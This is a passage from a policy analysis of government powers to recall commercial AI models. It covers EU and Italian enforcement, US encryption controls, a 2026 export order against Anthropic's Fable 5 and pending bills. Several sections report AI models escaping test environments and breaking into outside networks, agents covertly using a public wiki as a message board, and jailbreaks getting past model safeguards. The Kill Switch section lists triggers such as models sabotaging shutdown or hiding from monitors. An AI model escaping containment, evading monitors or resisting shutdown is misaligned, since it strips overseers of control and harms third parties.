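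The EU protects developers mostly through procedure. The recitals published by the European Union (2024) refer to companies' rights under the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. The developer can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

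The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding and declaring that it has no further grounds to act. Anthropic's settlement in June was similar but gave the company less certainty, because Lutnick could still reimpose the controls.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first tool of choice (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 developers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler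 leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

On 11 September, the Commission spoke for the first time of a recall in connection with actual incidents. OpenAI had just confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Asked about this, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported.

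*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents, including where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Campaigners and some members of the European Parliament were urging EU leaders to go further, up to removing models from the market if necessary. The Commission does not appear to have requested any measure under Article 93 of the AI Act, so nobody knows how much evidence it would want before recalling a model or how EU courts would respond.

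### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy took AI products off its market years earlier without any law on AI recalls. Its data-protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's general privacy law. That law lets a regulator ban a company from processing people's personal data, which a chatbot can hardly operate without doing.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, that it had not told users enough about this, and that ChatGPT had no check to keep out children under 13. OpenAI had also recently leaked some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante issued the order without hearing from the company first, but gave it 20 days to report what it was doing about the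 problems.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. As with Fable 5, the order did not require a shutdown, but the company had no practical way to comply and keep the service running. But the outage affected only Italy, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, stayed available there.

About two weeks later the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain more clearly how it used data, let people object to having their data used for training, and ask users' ages. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

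The Garante had more difficulty with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could often still use it, and some could still reach the website.

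The order could not stop people from using the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone download and run the model, so an Italian company could keep using it on its own computers without sending data to China. The Garante had no privacy complaint against such use. But the order would have been nearly useless if the Garante had considered the model itself dangerous.

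The Italian cases show that a government had forced an AI product offline before June 2026, even if Washington had not. They also offer a fairly good example of an emergency order that a company can get lifted. The Garante acted before a hearing and relied on a law not designed for the purpose, much as Lutnick did. But it published its reasons at the start, and OpenAI knew within two weeks what it had to do to restore ChatGPT.

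### How the United States relaxed its controls on encryption

The closest American precedent for using export law against commercial software is the control of encryption in the 1990s. Early in the decade, the government treated strong encryption programs as munitions, and companies needed a State Department licence to export them. The National Security Agency did not want foreign governments and criminals to have messages it could not read.

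The limits depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992 companies could fairly easily get permission to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days and about 120 computers to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Americans could get a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break that way.

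Netscape could offer two versions because it sold copies and chose which one to send. Many companies found maintaining both too expensive and sold the weaker program everywhere. The export rule therefore reduced security for Americans, even though it did not cover them. Anthropic's American customers similarly lost Fable 5 because the company could not separate them from everyone else.

President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996 and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

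Several pressures contributed to the change. Mathematicians and programmers sued, and in May 1999 one federal appeals panel treated source code as protected speech. The White House announced the final relaxation four months later, which suggests that the litigation had some effect. But officials had already relaxed the rules twice before any appeals court had ruled against them, so the litigation cannot be the whole explanation.

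Foreign competition probably mattered more. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University and elsewhere counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign government that could not buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere, so the controls remained costly while their benefit shrank. American software companies made this argument to Congress, where a bill to remove most of the controls had more than 250 co-sponsors in the House by 1999. The administration may well have preferred to loosen the rules itself rather than have Congress do it.

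Anthropic made a version of the same argument when it compared Fable 5 with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If foreign models stay close to American ones in capability, the pressure to relax any lasting controls will grow. That pressure may take effect more slowly than it did for encryption. Anyone with a disk or an internet connection could copy an encryption program, so the programs spread abroad from the beginning despite the controls. Users can't copy a model on Anthropic's servers that way, and the government can keep it from foreign users for as long as the company complies.

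Relaxing the controls also left the government's legal power intact. Congress never passed the House bill, and no final court ruling struck the controls down. The Commerce Department still regulates encryption exports, with many exceptions. After most of a decade of argument, companies won better rules that were published and applied to everyone. Anthropic got its product back in 18 days but did not obtain a rule.

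### What makes a recall power acceptable

An exact definition of danger helps, but it does not distinguish accepted powers from improvised ones. The FAA's term "emergency" is at least as vague as "unacceptable risk" in the military-intelligence rule, yet few people questioned the agency's right to ground the 737 MAX. Acting before a hearing does not distinguish them either, because the FDA does so under laws that Congress wrote carefully.

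The better test is whether officials have to account for the order soon after they issue it. Elwell set out his evidence in public and told airlines which court they could go to. The FDA has to hear a company within days, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has to persuade a judge. These duties make officials more careful beforehand, since they know somebody will check their work. They also limit a company's losses from a mistaken order to days or weeks of sales. Lutnick had no comparable duty to explain himself to Anthropic, a judge or the public.

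It also matters that Congress clearly intended the agency to withdraw the product. A food company may dispute whether its peanut butter is contaminated, but it can't plausibly claim that the FDA lacks the authority to recall food. In June, the dispute was about both the facts and whether export law applied to remote use at all. The legal uncertainty would have remained even if Lutnick had given Anthropic a perfect hearing.

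### Where models differ from cars and drugs

Recalling a physical product takes a long time. A carmaker has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a dealer, and many never do. A hosted model becomes unavailable to everyone as soon as the developer switches it off. This makes an emergency order far more effective against a real danger, but it also makes a mistaken order more harmful, because hundreds of millions of users can lose a product before anyone has time to object.

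Central hosting also allows milder remedies. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over weaknesses in its Autopilot driver-assistance system, it updated their software over the internet, and the owners kept driving. Anthropic can also change Fable 5's filters remotely, block a single type of request or suspend a suspicious account. Officials therefore have less need to remove a hosted model completely than to remove contaminated food. The exception is a danger too urgent for the public to wait safely for a repair, and Anthropic's repair took until 30 June.

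Models are harder to recall once their weights have been published. A government can order the developer to stop distributing the files and tell websites to take them down, but it cannot find every copy or delete the ones on other people's computers. Contaminated food eventually spoils or gets eaten, whereas a copied model keeps working indefinitely, and whoever has it can remove its safeguards. A recall power could therefore take a model out of use only if the developer had kept control of it.

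## Should a government be able to withdraw a commercial AI model?

On 10 June 2026, two days before the June directive, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous AI models or reverse their release. When the government forced his company's models off the market, Anthropic objected, but repeated that officials should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. These positions are consistent, because a person can support a power and still object to how officials used it. Most of the political disagreement is about how much danger justifies an order and how far to trust the officials who issue it, so people can't be sorted simply into supporters and opponents of recalls.

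### Dangers that do not wait for a hearing

Supporters of a recall power can first argue that harm from an AI model could spread too quickly for a long investigation. Car accidents happen one at a time, so a regulator who suspects a faulty brake can often spend months testing it. But an attacker with a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) can run it against thousands of machines in a day.

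AI models have also made exploits cheap. When the developers of the Firefox browser repair a security flaw, the repair can appear in their public code before users receive the update. In an October test, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That month researchers also disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize".

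Models can also cause harm without an attacker. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July in which a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into a third party's live network. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, and its report urges the government to move faster on automated attack and defence, so the company gains if officials take the threat seriously. But the incident supports the general worry that developers don't fully control their models.

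The case is weaker evidence for a recall power in particular, because the model was in a test environment and officials had no product to take off the market. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the related point that an unreleased model can leak to an adversary or be misused inside the company, and that officials testing a model just before launch will be under pressure to finish quickly. She would rather have officials assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. They would then learn about many dangers before a recall became necessary.

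David Sacks made a different argument, about who should judge how serious a flaw is. Anthropic had called the jailbreak minor, and Sacks replied, "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG believe" (New Kerala, 2026). The two sides still disagree about the jailbreak, but he was right that a developer should not be the final judge of its own safeguards, because a company that loses sales every day a model is offline may honestly underestimate a flaw.

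Amazon, the "trusted partner", and the administration also had interests of their own. If an interested party should not judge alone, the decision needs a neutral evaluator. The Commerce Department already had a testing body, CAISI, which could have published a finding. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian says the administration instead told CAISI to stop publishing while it carried out the order. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had early access to an earlier Mythos model, so he also had a stake in getting the models back.

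Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it is a weaker justification for not giving reasons. According to a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 pm on 12 June about a "national security threat" and gave no further details. The letter followed more than four hours later. Unless the evidence was secret, officials could have written down at least a page of it in that time. The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos might explain some secrecy, but it would not explain withholding details of a jailbreak that Amazon had already described to Anthropic.

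### What the security experts said they lost

On 14 June a group of security specialists asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised their letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed.

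The letter described Mythos-class models as quite good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws and turning them into weapons. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos explained that a model that writes code has to recognise flaws in code, or it will write insecure programs, so Anthropic never meant Fable 5 to refuse all security work. By his account, Amazon's researchers got it to find individual flaws and write code demonstrating them. Mythos can search a huge program for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a complete attack, which is much more dangerous. Stamos said Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this.

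He would therefore restrict models only if they can produce complete working attacks. He thinks finding single flaws is now so easy that banning it would mainly hurt people repairing their own software. He told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

Stamos is the chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security startup, and many of the other signatories buy or sell tools of this kind. They also know the subject better than most officials. But their claim that the outage hurt defenders is hard to reconcile with their claim that other models could do everything Amazon got from Fable 5. If so, defenders could use those models during the outage, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, which Stamos called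 lucky because companies had not had time to build it into important systems.

The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more. Krikorian wrote that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release after working with Mythos Preview, the model's predecessor. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws but a less certain practical gain in finding them. For two weeks, the selected American organisations went without whatever help Mythos 5 gave defenders, and partners abroad went without it for longer.

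The Stamos letter is most persuasive about Mythos 5, the model whose users Anthropic chose because they defend important software. The letter's argument that the jailbreak revealed nothing new is a good reason to think the order against Fable 5 was unnecessary, but it also implies that the order did defenders little harm.

### How much time a recall buys

A recall does not stop other developers from building an equally capable model, and some of them publish their weights. The benefit of a recall therefore depends partly on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears.

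Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured the gap in July with its own tests, which included single hacking tasks and simulated attacks on a whole computer network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the network attack result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

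| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on single tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 |

If a model were permanently recalled in June and the gap stayed near these figures, open-weight models would match its abilities by about the end of the year. The actual recall lasted 18 days, about a tenth of that time.

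The delay may be even shorter than half a year, because recalling one company's model leaves its competitors' closed models on sale. GPT-5.6, which roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability, was on general release four weeks after the June directive. Like Fable 5, it had safeguards, so attackers could not use its abilities freely. If Anthropic was right that older models already had the limited abilities Amazon demonstrated, a recall did not delay attackers' access to those abilities at all.

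Some commentators concluded that restrictions were already pointless. Uren (2026) wrote in late June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot. This was premature, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model that month, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. By 29 September, however, Anthropic's researchers said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, and benefits from the comparison, but the finding fits AISI's warning that users can strip safeguards from open weights.

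A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them well. The organisations Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models spread, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. Open-source projects had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by late May, according to a count Krikorian cites. He called the benefit of an export control "friction", which he thought had some value but did not consider safety.

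The June directive handled this badly because it shut out defenders along with everyone else, which wasted part of whatever time it gained. Officials could have blocked public access to a dangerous model while keeping it available to the people repairing software. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted its April release this way, and Lutnick ended up with a similar arrangement on 26 June. The security argument supports this kind of staged access much better than it supports a complete shutdown.

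### People who have to plan around an order

A developer spends years and large sums on a model before earning anything from it. It can plan for a strict rule if it knows the rule in advance, but in June Anthropic could not have looked up how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Stamos contrasted this with aviation, saying that when regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. He exaggerated a little, since the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months and Boeing could not have predicted that at the start. Still, Boeing had long-established safety rules to work from, and nothing similar existed for Anthropic.

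Companies that use AI models also need predictability. They increasingly build models into software that runs all day, such as programs that answer customers or check code. Stamos thought that if the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8, which many companies relied on, their systems would have failed worldwide. He said most had no automatic way to switch to another supplier, and those that could switch had not tested their prompts on a different model.

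Foreign employees of American developers had the least warning. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the two models regardless of their role or record, and a researcher could comply only by becoming a permanent resident or a citizen. The government can point out that makers of advanced chips have long needed licences before foreign employees could see controlled technology, but those companies normally know which technology is on the list before they hire someone to work on it.

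Supporters of a recall power can reasonably point out that drug companies, carmakers and food producers attract investment although the government can order their products off the market. Investors may even prefer such a power, because buyers trust products more when the government can remove bad ones. However, these examples support a power with known conditions, and investors in Anthropic had no stated conditions for when the next order could be issued.

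Developers and their customers cannot claim that the risk is theirs alone to accept. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, much of the harm falls on patients who never agreed to Anthropic's terms of service. Customers could be victims too, for example if criminals use Fable 5 to break into a bank that uses it to write software. Arguments for commercial freedom are weakest when a product endangers outsiders, which is why few people object to food recalls.

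Customers may respond to unpredictable recalls by turning to models that are harder to control. Stamos described a blog post by Niels Provos, who built much of Google's security infrastructure, predicting that companies would now keep an open-weight model as a backup. That would be sensible for each company, because nobody else can switch off a model the company runs on its own computers. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, repair its safeguards remotely or ban an attacker. If fear of recalls moves many customers to such models, the government will have less control than before.

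### What allies made of it

The directive treated Britain and Japan the same as Russia. It came just before a meeting of G7 leaders, and Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* described international repercussions. Hendrix reported alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI when Washington might revoke access case by case.

Britain had particular grounds for complaint. Anthropic says that AISI, a British government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Under the letter, its British testers would have needed a licence to use the model. Later in June, as Uren noted, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. At the time, organisations in four of those five countries still could not use the new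 American models to prepare.

A defender of the order could say that an exemption for allies would have been easy to exploit, because a user's location and nationality are hard to verify online. Washington could also expect allies to keep using American models, since they have few alternatives. Stamos said that only three large American companies and four or five Chinese laboratories were really competing at the frontier, and that Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was not "in the game".

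That lack of choice makes a sudden break with American suppliers unlikely. It may also make allied governments more anxious to find an alternative, and the most capable models they can run themselves are mostly Chinese. The reports from June describe worry but no cancelled contracts, so a loss of American influence remains a prediction. That loss would be much more plausible if Washington cut off allies a second time.

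### One company and a few chosen customers

Stamos offered two explanations for the order. Officials may have been sincerely worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they did not fully understand, or they may have found an excuse to punish "a politically disfavored company." Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and in August a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against it in that dispute. That history makes the second explanation worth taking seriously, but it is not evidence of why Lutnick signed the letter in June.

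The administration can point out that it also restrained OpenAI that month, which was not an enemy. Even Conner, who calls the administration's informal controls a licensing system, accepts that another administration might have acted against Anthropic in much the same way. His concession is persuasive because his think tank, the Center for American Progress, leans left and has no reason to protect Trump.

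But the government treated the two companies differently. It made a request to OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic an order after launch, under threat of criminal penalties. Stamos added that GPT-5.5, which was openly on sale, didn't need to be tricked into carrying out the kind of task Amazon had tested, because it had no comparable filter. If he is right, the government acted against a company with a flawed filter but not against one with no comparable filter. Developers might conclude that promising fewer safeguards lowers their risk of government action.

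Sacks would answer that the filter mattered because Anthropic itself considered the model behind it too dangerous for the public. It is less clear how different that model was from its competitors. AISI ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 through a simulated multi-step attack ten times each, and Krikorian reports that Mythos Preview finished it three times and GPT-5.5 twice. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview, but the result doesn't suggest that Anthropic's models were far more capable than their competitors.

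Officials also decided who could use new models first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but had not expected to need approval for each customer or to start with only about 20. Early access is worth money because it lets a software company find and repair flaws in its products, or build new ones, while its competitors wait.

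There is no public evidence that officials chose partners for political reasons, and it makes sense to start with organisations that protect important systems. But the officials published no criteria, so even an honest administration cannot show that it treated everyone alike. Conner's concession answers the charge of bad motives, but an unfair official could have issued the June directive in the same words as a fair one.

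### Did the standard halt new releases?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic predicted that the government's standard, if applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". New releases continued, with Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 becoming public in early July. By November, Anthropic had released an improved version of the recalled model. This version, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record on Epoch AI's general capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

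This does not quite refute Anthropic's prediction, which was that no model could stay on sale if the government treated every developer as it had treated Anthropic. The government never applied such a standard to another company. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every narrow jailbreak, and that the government had recalled Fable 5 over one such jailbreak. The first premise is probably correct, and the prediction follows if the second describes the government's standard accurately.

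Sacks had described a less demanding standard. He objected to a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable, a concern that would apply only to models with the most dangerous abilities. In June, that standard might have covered a handful of products, and the rest of the industry could have continued as before. It would affect more developers each year as ordinary models improve, so Anthropic's warning may become more convincing.

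The recall ended when Lutnick accepted a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in nearly every case. If officials had demanded perfect safeguards, they would have kept Fable 5 offline. They seem to have wanted a prompt repair and a promise of cooperation, a standard that delays releases without stopping them. OpenAI's 13-day delay is consistent with this. Anthropic was therefore right that the standard it inferred from the order would have been unworkable, but it overestimated how consistently the government meant to apply it.

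Chinese developers faced no such delays from Washington. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Yet Z.ai also began by giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, which suggests that developers will sometimes limit a launch without an order from Lutnick.

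### Who wants the power, and on what terms

Amodei set out his terms before he had any reason to fear an order. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that for several years the right policy had been transparency, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have missed them. He thought Mythos Preview had changed that. He now wanted the government to treat the most powerful models somewhat like aircraft:

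- A qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- If the assessment showed unacceptable risks in one of these areas, the government could block the release or reverse it.
- The law would need safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

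The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wanted developers to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

The June directive met only part of his proposal. It concerned a cyber risk, one of the four risks he had listed, but the assessment came from a business partner, and nothing in the process guarded against favouritism. He can therefore object to the directive without abandoning his proposal.

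Amodei's proposal would also suit his company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". A threshold based on computing power would spare small developers, which weakens the charge. The charge is more convincing in the case of open-weight developers, because they cannot reverse a release. A regulator with the power to reverse releases might reasonably refuse to let them publish a dangerous model at all, a problem Anthropic would not have because it sells only remote access. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggested that the recall might help the company, since a rushed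 and opaque order makes businesses want the kind of predictable law that Anthropic had asked for.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI accepted temporary government control but rejected a permanent version. It objected to officials vetting its customers, but not to testing. OpenAI had reason to object because it wants to launch on time, but it also wants to keep the government as a customer, so it had reason to be polite.

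Trump's position has shifted back and forth. His executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the June directive. In November, Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are compatible if he wants officials to be able to act in an emergency without permanent rules. That arrangement would give his administration the most discretion, which would also make its actions the hardest for everyone else to predict.

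Stamos disagrees with all three because he doubts that regulating general-purpose models will achieve much, since people can download open-weight ones. He would start with consumer products such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. But according to Defense One (2026), he also asked in his letter that any law on models be made democratically, with advice from industry and academia, and enforced transparently, with "appropriate time" for a company to fix a problem. Krikorian asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks on it.

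Those requests have much in common with Amodei's, although the three men have different commercial interests. The time allowed for repairs is the hardest part to reconcile with the administration's view. A company loses little if it is given a month to fix a harmless flaw, but a month is far too long if attackers are already exploiting one. The food-recall law lets officials act first but requires them to hear the company within two days. Neither Anthropic's objections of 12 June nor Sacks's defence of the order would rule out a similar arrangement for AI models.

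## What would the bills in Congress change?

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would confirm most of the power Lutnick claimed in June. The FRONTIER Act would replace that power, at least for catastrophic risks, with one subject to deadlines and a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that escape human control, which was not the problem with Fable 5. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require officials to persuade a judge before stopping a model. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

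### Adding remote access to export law

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the activities ECRA covers, which already include exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so that BIS could require licences for it and punish violations.

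Supporters mostly talk about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, describes the bill as closing a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use advanced AI chips they cannot legally buy. But the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* doesn't mention chips. It has four parts:

- A foreign person gains access to an item that is subject to US export jurisdiction.
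- The access runs through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* confirms that the bill covers software and technology as well as goods. That would almost certainly include Fable 5's weights. A developer could still argue that a customer who sends a prompt gets access to a service, not to the weights. That argument would be hard to win, because the bill's main purpose is to reach people who use a chip without possessing it, and using a model without possessing it is much the same. The French engineer in California would also need a licence, because the definition depends on her nationality and her distance from the server, not on which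 country she is in.

The bill may give developers one protection that Anthropic did not have in June. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which suggests that a company that took reasonable care to screen its users would not be in breach if a foreigner still gained access.

The bill amends ten sections of ECRA, but not section 4817, the power over emerging technologies that Lutnick cited. A future Secretary would therefore have to rely on ECRA's general powers, and BIS would first have to add remote access to rules such as section 744.22. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access and their economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. That duty applies to regulations, so a later letter to a single company would apparently not trigger it. The bill also keeps ECRA's exclusion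 of ordinary court review.

### A shutdown order for models out of control

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The models were active on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered other companies' systems without permission.

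The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, to cut off all users or a single account, and to shut the model down. The power to order a shutdown would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could use it only after determining that one of these incidents "has occurred":

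- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

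The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. A company that defies the order risks a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, but the bill has no criminal penalties.

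Its critics mainly object that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is itself a security weakness. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the mechanism to an encryption chip, developed by the National Security Agency in 1993, that had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit the same opening. The article warns that attackers would target the switch in the same way, and that foreign governments would hesitate to run American AI agents that someone in the United States could turn off. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar complaint.

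The sponsors respond by pointing to the summer's incidents. Rep. Ted Lieu said it was "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the government have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). This response doesn't address the objection directly, but the bill partly does. It would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

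The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also strained, as CyberScoop partly concedes. The chip gave the government its own access, while under this bill the developer would control the off switch. The bill applies to companies that offer models through a hosted or similar service, and those companies can already turn their models off, as Anthropic did on 12 June. The objection would be stronger if Homeland Security used its power to redefine the covered companies to extend the duty to models installed inside, for example, a power company's own systems. A developer would then have to build a remote connection that does not exist today.

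CyberScoop has a better point about testing. The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a model loose on the internet has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could fairly have argued that the exemption protected it.

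### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by providing help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon when that help is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

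An order would go through these stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue one on a preliminary determination. The developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent, in which case the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must hand over all the information it relied on, and it bears the burden of proof.
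3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. **Court.** The federal trial court in Washington can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must withdraw it once the developer has met them. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days. A company that disobeys an order faces up to $10 million a day in civil penalties, and a person who wilfully disobeys one faces up to 10 years in prison.

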